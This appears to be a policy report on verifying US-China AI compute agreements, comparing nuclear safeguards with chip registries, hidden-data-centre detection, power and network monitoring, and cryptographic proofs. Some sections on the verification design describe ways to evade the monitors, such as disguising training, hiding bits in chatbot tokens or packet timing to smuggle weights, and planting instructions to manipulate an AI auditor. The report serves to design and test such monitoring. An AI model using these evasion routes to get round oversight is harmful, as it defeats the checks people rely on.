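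Armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres. Harack and colleagues intend their methods to work even for sensitive uses without exposing secrets, while MIRI's draft allows more automatic monitoring and fewer visits from foreigners at sensitive sites. Neither government would be likely to sign without an exception like this, but the exception would give a state that wanted to train a banned model good reason to do it on a military base.

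## Counting controlled items and finding hidden ones

Inspectors can visit only the places they know about. A state that wanted to break an AI agreement could follow the rules at its declared data centres and train the banned model at an undeclared one. Nuclear inspectors had this problem in Iraq, where they checked declared uranium for years while the government worked towards a bomb in nearby buildings. An agreement on AI chips would need good accounts of declared chips and some way of finding undeclared ones.

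### Accounting for plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not turn nuclear material from power stations and laboratories into weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons must declare all such material in peaceful use and let IAEA inspectors verify it. The IAEA (2025) reported more than 3,000 of these checks, called safeguards, at over 1,300 facilities in 2024.

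Each facility keeps accounts much as a shop does. The operator measures its stock at the start of a period, records what arrives and leaves, and measures the stock again at the end. Inspectors then calculate the "material unaccounted for":

(opening stock + arrivals − departures) − closing stock

If a store begins with 50 fuel assemblies, receives 20 and ships 10, inspectors should find 60. If they find 59, somebody has made a mistake or taken an assembly. For items that people can count, the IAEA expects no difference between the records and the count. For powders and liquids, the two never match exactly, because every measurement has some error and some material sticks to the pipes.

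The IAEA decides how large a gap matters by using a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. These figures allow for material lost in manufacture.

At a large plant, the measurement error can be as large as the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1 per cent in the accounts of a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel. If the plant handles 800 kilograms of plutonium a year, the standard deviation is 8 kilograms. Inspectors might investigate only gaps above 16 kilograms, to limit false alarms. Someone who removed 8 kilograms would then have only about a 16 per cent chance of triggering an investigation. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and seals, which do not depend on weighing.

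Inspectors also have to notice a loss in time to respond. According to its 2001 glossary, the IAEA aimed to detect the removal of a significant quantity within one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in used fuel, and one year for material that needs further enrichment or a reactor. The agency allowed longer periods in countries where it had concluded that nothing was hidden. But it also estimated that a well-prepared state could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days, so such a state could take the metal just after an inspection and finish the components weeks before the next one.

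### What inspectors missed in Iraq

In Hansard (1991), a British minister describes the inspections in Iraq before the Gulf War. The IAEA had regularly visited the declared facilities and reported no significant diversion of the material there, yet Iraq had been trying to build a bomb.

Much of the work began at Tuwaitha, a research centre south of Baghdad that the inspectors already visited. The site had hundreds of buildings, and the inspectors had access to four locations on it, according to an interview in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, published by the US government laboratory PNNL. Iraq had also built a second set of facilities for producing bomb material, separate from the declared ones but close to them (University of Melbourne's Pursuit, 2022).

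Baute (2004), who directed the IAEA's Iraq office, wrote in *Timeline IRAQ* that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had escaped detection for a decade. Governments at the time assumed that countries which had promised not to build nuclear weapons would keep their promise, so inspectors needed to check only what those countries declared. Baute blamed this assumption for the failure.

After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors unconditional access to sites, documents and people, but they still needed years to understand Iraq's weapons programme. Iraq denied any work on weapons until the seventh inspection, in October 1991, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Inspectors wiped surfaces and analysed the particles they picked up, and traced the equipment Iraq had bought abroad. In 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had supervised the weapons programmes,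 fled the country. Iraq then handed over large quantities of documents before he could reveal their contents.

The IAEA began a reform programme in 1993, which led to the Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept it must report much more than their stocks of nuclear material, including uranium mines, related research and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site, normally with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there for an inspection. They can also take environmental samples elsewhere to look for traces of undeclared work. Baute thought inspectors with these powers would have prevented most of the secret work at Tuwaitha.

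The protocol is voluntary, and by June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had accepted it, according to the IAEA. Even in those states, inspectors need years of evidence before they can say that a country has no hidden nuclear material. The EU (2026) noted that the IAEA had reached this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others. Even a correct inventory is of limited use once inspectors lose access to the material. The EU also noted that the IAEA had been unable to verify highly enriched uranium that Iran had previously declared, because Iran was not cooperating.

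Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure of safeguards in states that had accepted the Additional Protocol. The older system had repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, although the governments involved abandoned their programmes or were discovered before they had a bomb. The record is encouraging, but it includes only violations that were eventually discovered, and the states most likely to cheat may be the least likely to accept the protocol.

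### Satellites and the SALT rule

Governments can photograph another country from space without its permission. Treaties call the satellites that do this, together with radars and other remote sensors, "national technical means" of verification. The 1972 agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) had no on-site inspections, and the United States and the Soviet Union relied on national technical means to check compliance. The agreements limited large objects such as missile silos and submarines, which analysts could count in photographs.

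The two governments agreed not to interfere with each other's national technical means, which ruled out blinding a satellite that was checking the treaty. They also agreed not to hide weapons deliberately in ways that would impede this checking, though neither had to change its existing construction practices. The concealment rule led to arguments. When American crews put shelters over missile silos they were working on, the Soviet Union complained that it could not see underneath. The United States said the shelters were for bad weather, but later made them smaller.

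An AI agreement could copy the ban on interference almost word for word. The rule on concealment would need more work, because the chips in a data centre are always indoors and out of sight. Governments could instead agree not to disguise the things analysts look for, such as cooling equipment and power lines.

Photographs alone may also create suspicions that they cannot settle. Inspectors were absent from Iraq from 1998 until November 2002. Commercial satellite pictures became available during that time, but Baute found them far from sufficient for judging whether Iraq was doing nuclear work. Defectors' stories were often impossible to check. Within about three months of returning, inspectors resolved most of the concerns that governments had raised. A satellite picture of a possible data centre would likewise be most useful if it led to a visit.

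### Tracking chips from the factory

AI chips are easier to track than plutonium powder because people can count them and give each one a serial number. They are also hard to make. Nearly all advanced processors come from the Taiwanese company TSMC. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore record most new chips before anyone could hide them.

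The difficult part of a chip registry is covering China, which makes some AI chips in its own factories. A registry that covered only TSMC would miss those chips. The United States would want inspectors in the Chinese factories, and China would want similar access to the factories, some of them in Taiwan, that supply American companies.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of controlling or monitoring AI hardware. A registry that tracks each chip from manufacture to destruction would take engineering work but no fundamental research. It would use the same arithmetic as nuclear accounting. Suppose a data centre starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 20,000, transfers 5,000 to another site and destroys 1,000. Inspectors should find 114,000. If they find 113,400, then 600 chips are missing, and the operator cannot attribute the gap to an inaccurate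 scale because chips are counted, not weighed.

AI has no equivalent of the 8 kilograms, so how worrying 600 missing chips are depends on the agreement. If they are Nvidia H100s running at half their top speed, they could reach the training limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, 10²⁴ FLOP, in about 19 days. Inspectors would need to count at least every two or three weeks to find the gap before the training run ended. Two other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take the same chips more than 50 years.

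Inspectors could also check a chip's location remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge, and the chip replies using a stored secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres from the server. Replies to several servers narrow the area further. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

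The method can show that a chip is in roughly the right region, but not that it is in the right building. A slow connection makes a chip look farther away than it is, so an honest owner may fail the test. A chip that does not reply may be broken, switched off or stolen. The result also depends on the key staying secret, because someone who copied it could answer from another machine. Ansari thinks a software version is feasible soon, but that strong protection against tampering needs more research.

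### Checking a sample

Inspectors can't examine every chip in a large country, but they can check a random sample, as they did with missiles under New START. If f is the share of chips being misused and n is the number of random checks, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose country A declares 100,000 chips and is secretly using 1 per cent of them for a banned training run. With f at 0.01 and n at 300, the result is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. The IAEA uses a slightly more exact formula, which accounts for inspectors not picking the same item twice, and it also gives 300 checks for this example. The size of the fleet hardly matters as long as the share stays the same, so 300 checks would work about as well for a million chips.

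But a violation may involve a fixed number of chips, not a fixed share. If 1,000 chips are enough for a banned run, they make up 1 per cent of a fleet of 100,000 but only 0.01 per cent of a fleet of ten million. In the larger fleet, inspectors would need about 30,000 checks for the same 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The countries with the most chips, which also have the most secrets to protect, would have to accept the most checks.

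The formula assumes that an inspector who picks a misused chip will recognise the violation. If the test works only half the time, the probability that 300 checks will detect the cheating falls from 95 per cent to about 78 per cent. Inspectors must also choose from the whole list, because a training run uses chips that are close together, and 300 checks in one building give no information about the building next door. Sampling from the list cannot find a chip that A never declared, however large the sample.

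### Finding undeclared data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divided the control of AI chips into three tasks:

- preventing banned computations on monitored chips;
- making sure that new chips go only to monitored sites;
- finding existing chips that are not being monitored.

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, concluded that if an agreement had to cover smaller and smaller groups of chips, finding hidden chips would be the first task to become impossible. Inspectors who already know where a chip is can watch it whether it belongs to a group of 100,000 or 100, and can cut off the site's power if they cannot tell what it is doing. Governments can track new chips, or stop production, because few factories make them. But a hidden data centre becomes harder to find as it shrinks.

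The figures on existing chips come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch had located the data centres that house about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. The other 85 per cent are not necessarily hidden, since Epoch looked only for very large sites and used public sources. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without identifying the owners, and the rest belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners.

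Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these chips, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. A single site with a million chips would use about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces and would be very hard to conceal. But the same chips could be split among a hundred sites of 10,000 each.

Analysts find large data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A building with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts (MW), nearly all of which becomes heat. It can fit on 2,000 square metres of land, and very few buildings that small have rows of cooling towers. Smaller data centres look more like ordinary buildings. The last column of the table below assumes that each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second.

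| H100s or equivalent | Power | What a satellite could see | Data centres with at least this much power | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | 335 to 1,325 | 12 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels | Under 30,000 | 4 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 | 3 years |

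The evidence for the 10 MW limit is thin. It comes from one researcher's image-recognition program, which found every data centre above 10 MW in its test but missed all four below that size. Four sites are too few to show that small data centres cannot be found, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. Their explanation, that small data centres look like supermarkets, is more persuasive than the test, because a better camera will not help much if that is true.

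Electricity records have a similar weakness. Unlike an office, a data centre draws steady power day and night, but so do refrigerated warehouses and cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone had at least 137 such mines. The records also belong to the power companies, so a foreign government would need its rival's cooperation to see them.

All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide a data centre. A government could put one where its heat and power use would attract no attention, and limit the number of people who know about it. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips under these conditions, although they think the upper end would be difficult. Informants and purchase records might then be more useful than satellites, as they were in Iraq. But a small site has few staff who could inform on it, and its chips leave no trace like the uranium particles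 that inspectors wiped off surfaces in Iraq.

Several small sites could also work together. To be cautious, Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train a large model across distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. Inspectors would then have to look for small sites even if each one was harmless by itself.

Koopmanschap and Barten found that eight existing proposals for AI agreements focus more on monitoring known chips than on the other two tasks. But because progress on detection may be harder, they do not conclude that researchers should now work mainly on it. If governments track every new chip, they need to search only for hidden chips made before the agreement began. Those chips would also wear out, and whoever hid them could not easily replace them.

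Their ranking covers only technical obstacles. They did not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or whether either would admit inspectors to its chip factories. If China refused, new chips could disappear as easily as old ones, and the search for hidden sites would never end. They also left out ordinary graphics cards, which are far more numerous than AI chips and much harder to track.

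The risk from a hidden site again depends on the training limit. A site with 10,000 chips could pass 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, in little more than a day, so satellites would give almost no protection against a determined cheat. The same site would need just over three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, which would give informants and intelligence agencies much longer to find it, though ten such sites working together could get there in about four months. A higher limit is therefore easier to enforce, but it permits more powerful models, and governments would have to lower it as training became more efficient.

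## Checking a computation without revealing its secrets

Inspectors who have found a data centre still have to learn what its chips are calculating, while the owner wants to keep the model and customers' data secret. Nuclear inspectors face the same conflict over warheads. Measuring an object's radiation can show whether it is a warhead, but a detailed measurement also reveals much of the design. Physicists have spent decades working on tests that would show whether an object is a warhead and reveal nothing else, and AI researchers are adapting some of their ideas.

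### Confirming a warhead without learning its design

Under New START, inspectors could simply count covered objects. Russia had no reason to pass off a dummy as a warhead, because the dummy would have used up part of its limit. A treaty that required states to dismantle warheads would give them a reason to, because they could hand over dummies and keep the real weapons.

One way to inspect a warhead without revealing secret measurements is to use an information barrier, a sealed box that contains a radiation detector and a simple computer. The computer analyses the readings and shows only a green or red light, so nobody sees the readings. It can test for general attributes, such as whether an object contains more than a certain mass of plutonium, or compare the object with a template, a recording from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust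 AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes two such systems, CIVET and TRIS. CIVET runs jointly developed software on hardware simple enough for both sides to examine, and TRIS uses custom hardware to analyse a compressed version of the radiation spectrum.

Both sides have to trust the box, but the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to give a false pass, and the host worries that it secretly stores the readings. Cankaya quotes a review that found no accepted method of proving that an electronic system has no vulnerabilities. Templates have a further weakness. If the host supplies a dummy when the inspectors record the template, every similar dummy will pass afterwards. Inspectors could reduce this risk by taking the template from a missile they pick at random, because a country is unlikely to keep dummies on the missiles it relies on.

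*A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014), by Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston, describes a way to do without the trusted computer. It uses an idea from cryptography called a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A beam of neutrons passes through the object and leaves tiny bubbles in a set of detectors behind it. The pattern of bubbles would normally form a picture of the warhead. To prevent this, the host secretly preloads each detector with enough bubbles that a genuine warhead would bring them all to the same fixed total.

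Suppose the fixed number is 1,000, and a genuine warhead lets through 300 neutrons at one spot and 700 at another. The host loads the first detector with 700 bubbles and the second with 300, and the inspector then counts about 1,000 in both. If a dummy lets through 500 at the first spot, the total there is 1,200. Random variation is only about 32, the square root of 1,000, so an excess of 200 is obvious.

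The host could still cheat by loading the detectors to suit a dummy. To prevent this, the host must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly decides which set goes behind the template warhead and which goes behind the object being inspected. If the host loaded each set to suit a different object, it has an even chance of a mismatch in each test and less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing ten. In 2016 a team that included Glaser and Goldston tested the method on patterns of steel and aluminium cubes, not on a warhead.

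No treaty has used an information barrier, a template or a zero-knowledge test to authenticate warheads. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on information barriers from 1996 to 2002 but never deployed them. Treaties have used radiation detectors only for simpler checks. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors under the INF Treaty measured neutrons to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the SS-25. Under New START, inspectors used a neutron detector only to confirm that objects were not nuclear. Advocates of similar tests for AI are therefore borrowing from laboratory research that governments have not yet relied on.

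### A claim with two parts

Suppose country A runs a cluster of 10,000 AI chips and tells country B that the cluster only served an approved model and trained nothing. B must confirm that the answers the cluster sent to customers came from the approved model. It must also confirm that the chips did nothing else, which is harder because A will not have kept a record of work it wants to hide.

*Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that public documents and normal paid access were generally not enough for customers to confirm even that a provider was serving the model evaluators had tested.

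In November 2026, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and European researchers. The paper treats oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary. Roughly, B can have someone examine A's records, check A's calculations directly, or put equipment in the data centre. Some methods combine these approaches. For instance, rerunning a calculation is a form of proof, but B also needs equipment to identify which calculations to rerun.

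### Oversight by an AI auditor

If B's experts read A's code and logs, they would learn A's secrets. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) replaces them with an AI auditor that runs in a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner should be unable to read or change. B sends questions about the files, such as whether the logs contain a training job. The auditor may answer only true, false, unsure or error, and the enclave signs the result so that nobody can alter it undetected.

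An answer with four possible values carries two bits of information. *Agentic Witnessing* limits the number of questions so that a hostile questioner can extract about 80 bits in a session, or 40 such answers. That is about as much information as ten letters of text, far too little to copy a model whose weights fill a terabyte. But even one truthful answer to a question like "does the company use this training method?" could save a competitor months of experiments, so A would want to approve the questions as well as limit their number.

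The enclave has to be secure, and A must not be able to manipulate the auditor with instructions hidden in its files. In one version of the system, the company that runs the auditor's model also sees some of the data. The more serious limit for B is that the auditor reads only what A gives it. If A trained a model and deleted the logs of that training, the auditor would truthfully report that it found no training in the logs it received.

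### Proof by rerunning the work

Yonadav Shavit proposed an influential way to catch missing records in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The method uses hashes, short codes that a computer calculates from data. Changing a single number in the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the data. A company can therefore give an inspector a file's hash without revealing the file, and the inspector can detect if the company later substitutes another file.

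In Shavit's scheme, each AI chip occasionally stores a hash of the weights in its memory. The company keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. Inspectors read the hashes from a random sample of chips, and the company must account for each hash with a transcript. They then choose a few segments between saved copies and rerun the training from the first copy to see whether it produces the next. If a run has 1,000 segments, rerunning 30 of them takes 3 per cent of the original compute. The inspectors do this on computers that both sides trust, so they do not need to see the weights or data.

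A cluster that only served an approved model should never store a hash of any other weights, so a single unexplained hash would contradict A's claim. The weakness is that the chips have to record hashes accurately while controlled by a government that may want to cheat. Later proposals instead collect evidence from the data centre's network cables, where B can install equipment without redesigning the chips.

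Cankaya's working paper follows one request through such a system. Suppose a customer asks A's chatbot for a cake recipe:

1. A device on the cable, called a network tap, hashes the question and the answer as they pass. B receives the hashes, and A keeps the text.
2. Weeks later, B picks some hashes at random and asks A to account for them.
3. A sends the recipe conversation and a record of the settings to a sealed auditing room inside its own data centre. If A changes the conversation, it no longer matches the hash.
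4. Separate computers, trusted by A, by B and by a third party, rerun the approved model on the question and compare the result with the recorded answer.
5. If the computers agree, B learns only that the sample passed.

The auditing room works like an information barrier, except that nobody has to trust a single box. B's computer would stop a false pass, and A can check everything that leaves the room. The fast AI chips that rerun the model may be untrustworthy, so a small trusted computer gives them the question but withholds the recorded answer to keep them from copying it. B's equipment could still leak information through deliberate failures. Each failure can carry one bit, so Cankaya would limit how many failures the two sides tolerate before they investigate.

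Reruns are useful only if the same question produces the same answer, which AI chips do not guarantee. They round numbers after each step, so the order of addition matters. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100, because each 0.4 disappears in the rounding, while 0.4 + 0.4 + 100 comes to 101. Such differences can occasionally change a word in the answer, which lets a cheat blame rounding for a mismatch. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) concluded that modern systems produce exactly repeatable results as long as the verifier knows the relevant details. According to Cankaya, these include the type of chip, the software versions, how the operator divided the model among chips and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the last changes from moment to moment, so recording these details adds little to A's records.

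If enough samples pass, B can be confident that nearly all the recorded answers came from the approved model, but it learns nothing about calculations that produced no network traffic.

### Proof by cryptography

A could also prove its answers without an auditing room. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs of inference, in which the operator commits to a set of weights, for example with a hash, and then proves that a given output came from those weights and a given input. B can check the proof without seeing the weights or rerunning the model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that many of these systems still reveal the model's architecture, meaning how its parts are arranged. Hiding the architecture as well usually takes more computation.

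Proving a computation already takes far longer than running it. In a test that Cankaya cites, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass of about 2,000 pieces of text through a model with 13 billion weights. At half its top speed, the same chip could run the pass in about a third of a second, so the proof took more than 2,000 times as long. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates proofs of inference as still requiring research and found that none of the four vendors it examined sold them. But FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, called real-time proofs for frontier models increasingly plausible in the coming years.

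B does not need proofs in real time, however. One A100 could prove 300 randomly chosen answers from a model of that size in under three days. Frontier models are much larger, but proving time grows more slowly than model size, and A could use more chips. Checking a sample could therefore become practical well before anyone can prove every answer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a much faster method with a weaker guarantee, in which the operator commits to all the intermediate results of a calculation and the verifier examines a few at random.

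Rounding may also cause a zero-knowledge proof to describe a slightly different calculation from the one the AI chips performed, because the proofs work with whole numbers while the chips use rounded decimals. Cankaya considers reproducing the chips' exact rounding inside a proof an open problem.

Researchers have extended these methods to training. Some systems prove every step of a training run, usually one that changes only a small part added to the model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that a model with hidden weights achieves a stated score on text the auditor can see, which shows what the finished model can do but not how the developer trained it. *Zero knowledge verification* (2026) estimates that a deployable proof of concept for its approach is about three years away and would add less than 10 per cent to the cost of training. Any of these could help A prove that a declared training run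 followed the rules, but none can prove that A did no undeclared training, because a proof covers only the calculation A chose to submit.

### Equipment at the boundary

B needs evidence about the whole cluster to support the claim that A trained nothing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a "secure gateway device" on the network links between a data centre and the outside world. The device is meant to stop A from getting the results of a hidden training run out of the data centre, but it doesn't detect the run itself.

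The gateway hashes the contents of everything that enters or leaves and sends the hashes to B, which can later ask A to explain any of them. A could hide a message in network packet fields whose values are arbitrary, so the gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers. To generate these numbers, A and B each commit to a number before seeing the other's, then combine the two, so neither controls the result. A could also encode a message in the timing of packets, so the gateway holds them briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.

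A has to be sure that B receives only hashes. The link to B therefore runs through an optical splitter, a piece of fused glass that sends a copy of the light to A. A can recalculate the hashes and compare them with the copy. Glass is much easier for both sides to inspect than a computer chip, and the design has no processor that both must trust.

The largest remaining leak is the chatbot's answers. If B's checks tolerate small rounding differences, A could hide about 0.1 bits in each token, the short piece of text a model produces at each step. A cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then send about 40 million hidden bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case in which every chip is busy and A controls every answer, but it shows why exact reruns are important. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cheat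 could send only about 1,000 bits a day by faking hardware failures.

So far the gateway is a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Their software simulation handled 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Similar equipment has reached the higher speed. The design also assumes that guards and sensors prevent A from using any other route, such as a smuggled disk or a hidden radio.

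A could still train a model and use it inside the cluster. Cankaya suggests an occasional memory wipe to destroy it. The verifier's equipment fills all the memory with random data and requests pieces of it back at short notice. If the chips return the right data fast enough, they have no room left for a hidden model. Wiping the working memory of a group of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes, and wiping its disks would take hours. The approved model would then have to be reloaded, so A would lose some business each time.

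### Evidence from the chips themselves

Many modern processors, including some AI chips, can already produce a signed statement of the software they are running, which is called attestation. The chip hashes the software at startup and signs the hash with a secret key installed at the factory. B could check whether the hash matches that of the approved serving program and learn nothing else. This would be a convenient way to prove A's claim, because a program that can only serve a model cannot train one.

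B would have to trust the company that made the chip and looked after the keys. That may satisfy a business customer, but China is unlikely to accept an American company's word about an American data centre. FAR.AI's report adds that current versions give limited protection against someone who can physically open the machine, and are generally unsuitable for the largest models. A statement from one chip also doesn't cover other chips that send none.

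A meter on the chip could instead count its operations, as an electricity meter counts kilowatt-hours. Nvidia's H100 already has such counters, but its designers meant them for finding faults and software can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat. One proposal would spread 10,000 small security blocks across each chip, taking up less than 1 per cent of an H100's area. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. A count alone would not settle A's claim, because training a model and serving one both use many operations. B would have to rerun some of the declared work to find out how much compute it needed, then check whether the meter had counted more.

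### Listening to the power supply

B can also measure a chip's electricity use from outside, with equipment that A's software cannot alter. Training and serving draw power in different patterns. Researchers usually use examples to teach a program to recognise training, and in two 2026 studies such programs identified training with 97 and 98 per cent accuracy. But when an operator disguised the training in ways the program had not seen, detection fell to as low as 43 per cent.

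Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether the current a chip draws can reveal undeclared training. He clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He taught a program to recognise the declared work, which was either serving a small language model or standing idle, and to flag everything else. The program needed no examples of training. Kimpson then hid training in five ways, for example by alternating it with serving or running both at once. The program flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained training. In a full day's test it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

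At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. B could ignore isolated alarms and investigate only when many chips raised them for hours, as they would during a large training run. The estimate is rough because the chip was idle for most of the 8.8 hours and served the model for less than half an hour. An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared, and ordinary scientific computing set it off too.

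The recording of honest work serves the same purpose as the warhead template and has the same weakness. Kimpson used about 28 minutes of declared work to set the alarm threshold. When he added 90 seconds of training to that recording, the program missed all of the best-disguised training and raised no extra false alarms that might have alerted B. B would therefore have to watch the chip while making the recording, then test the alarm by running some disguised training of its own.

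Kimpson's model had 168 million weights and ran on one chip, whereas A's cluster would serve much larger models to many customers with changing demands. The evidence for whole data centres is thinner. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) also detected training hidden among serving, but in simulated power readings. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same three, found that power readings limit hidden computation much more tightly if the verifier can rerun the declared work. This suggests that A's claim could be checked by using both methods together. Reruns would show how much power the approved model should use, and sensors would show whether the cluster used more.

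### Readiness and the first pilots

Ansari's April 2026 review rated mechanisms from "currently deployable" to "speculative" and concluded that the ones most needed for a treaty were the least mature. The table gives Ansari's ratings for three methods and *Beyond Training*'s rating for proofs of inference.

| Method | Rating | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Power readings for a whole site | Deployable for finding large loads, near-term for recognising AI | Other heavy computing looks similar |
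| Recognising training from power and network data | Deployable if the operator cooperates, near-term if it does not | Disguised training |
| Meters on the chip | Requires research | No working prototype |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of inference | Requires research | Cost at the scale of frontier models |

Ansari found no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Kimpson's test has since supplied some, though only for a single chip.

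Engineers have begun to build larger systems. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the British hardware company Amodo, describes the company's own pilot and that of the start-up Lucid Computing. Amodo, which also hosted the chip for Kimpson's test, is combining network taps with reruns on a rack of H200s. It uses DiFR, a statistical comparison that tolerates small rounding differences. This addresses the part of the claim about the approved model. Amodo also lists "only being used for inference and not training" among the claims that such systems might verify, but it wants governments and companies to decide which claims should come first.

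Lucid has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. It could provide a harder test than Kimpson's, which used disguises fixed in advance. A government that wanted to hide a training run would study the detector first and keep adjusting its disguise until the detector missed it. Amodo's account gives no error rates for either pilot.

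## Joint technical tests between rivals

A government is unlikely to rely on a monitoring method that only its rival's engineers have tested. The nuclear powers faced this problem when they tried to limit nuclear testing, so their scientists ran experiments together, sometimes years before there was a treaty to apply the results to.

### Twenty years of listening for explosions

A large underground explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, so countries can watch for secret nuclear tests with the instruments that record earthquakes. On 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to work out how to do this together. In *The GSE Story*, Console describes its task as specifying a worldwide network of seismic stations, the links for exchanging their data quickly and the centres that would process the data. The group had no say in whether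 states should ban testing, which helped it keep meeting after talks on a ban broke down in 1980.

More than 50 countries took part over two decades, and every report and procedure needed unanimous agreement. The group tested its designs in 1984, when stations exchanged short numerical summaries of their recordings over the network that weather services used, and again in 1991, when they exchanged the recordings themselves. A full-scale trial began in January 1995. By its second year, according to the United Nations, 43 primary and 87 auxiliary stations were sending data to an international centre.

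Shared experiments had settled how to check a nuclear test ban before states concluded the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, so the states could adopt a monitoring system that was already running. The experiments could not make governments want a ban, however, and the treaty has never entered into force because several countries, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. The monitoring network still operates, and it detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

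### Two explosions in 1988

The United States and the Soviet Union had a narrower dispute over compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Both said they were observing the limit, but neither had ratified the treaty, and in the 1980s the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

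The accusation depended on a conversion that van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, set out. Seismologists estimate an explosion's power from the strength of the waves it sends through the earth:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for the site

The Americans calculated A and B from past explosions of known yield, mostly in Nevada. Hot rock beneath Nevada weakens the waves, but the rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan does not, so the same bomb looks bigger there. The Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska, where the rock also carries waves well. In 1977 a US Air Force review panel accepted that Soviet readings needed a correction, but recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested. As a result, Soviet tests close to the limit appeared to be over it.

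Even with the right correction, American officials treated the method as accurate only to a factor of two, so 95 per cent of readings of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Pentagon witness told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of producing such a low reading, and was just as likely to produce one above 600, so no country could rely on the error to hide a violation. Combining several kinds of seismic wave would have reduced the error. With n independent methods, the factor of two falls to 2^(1/√n), or about 1.6 for two methods and 1.5 for three.

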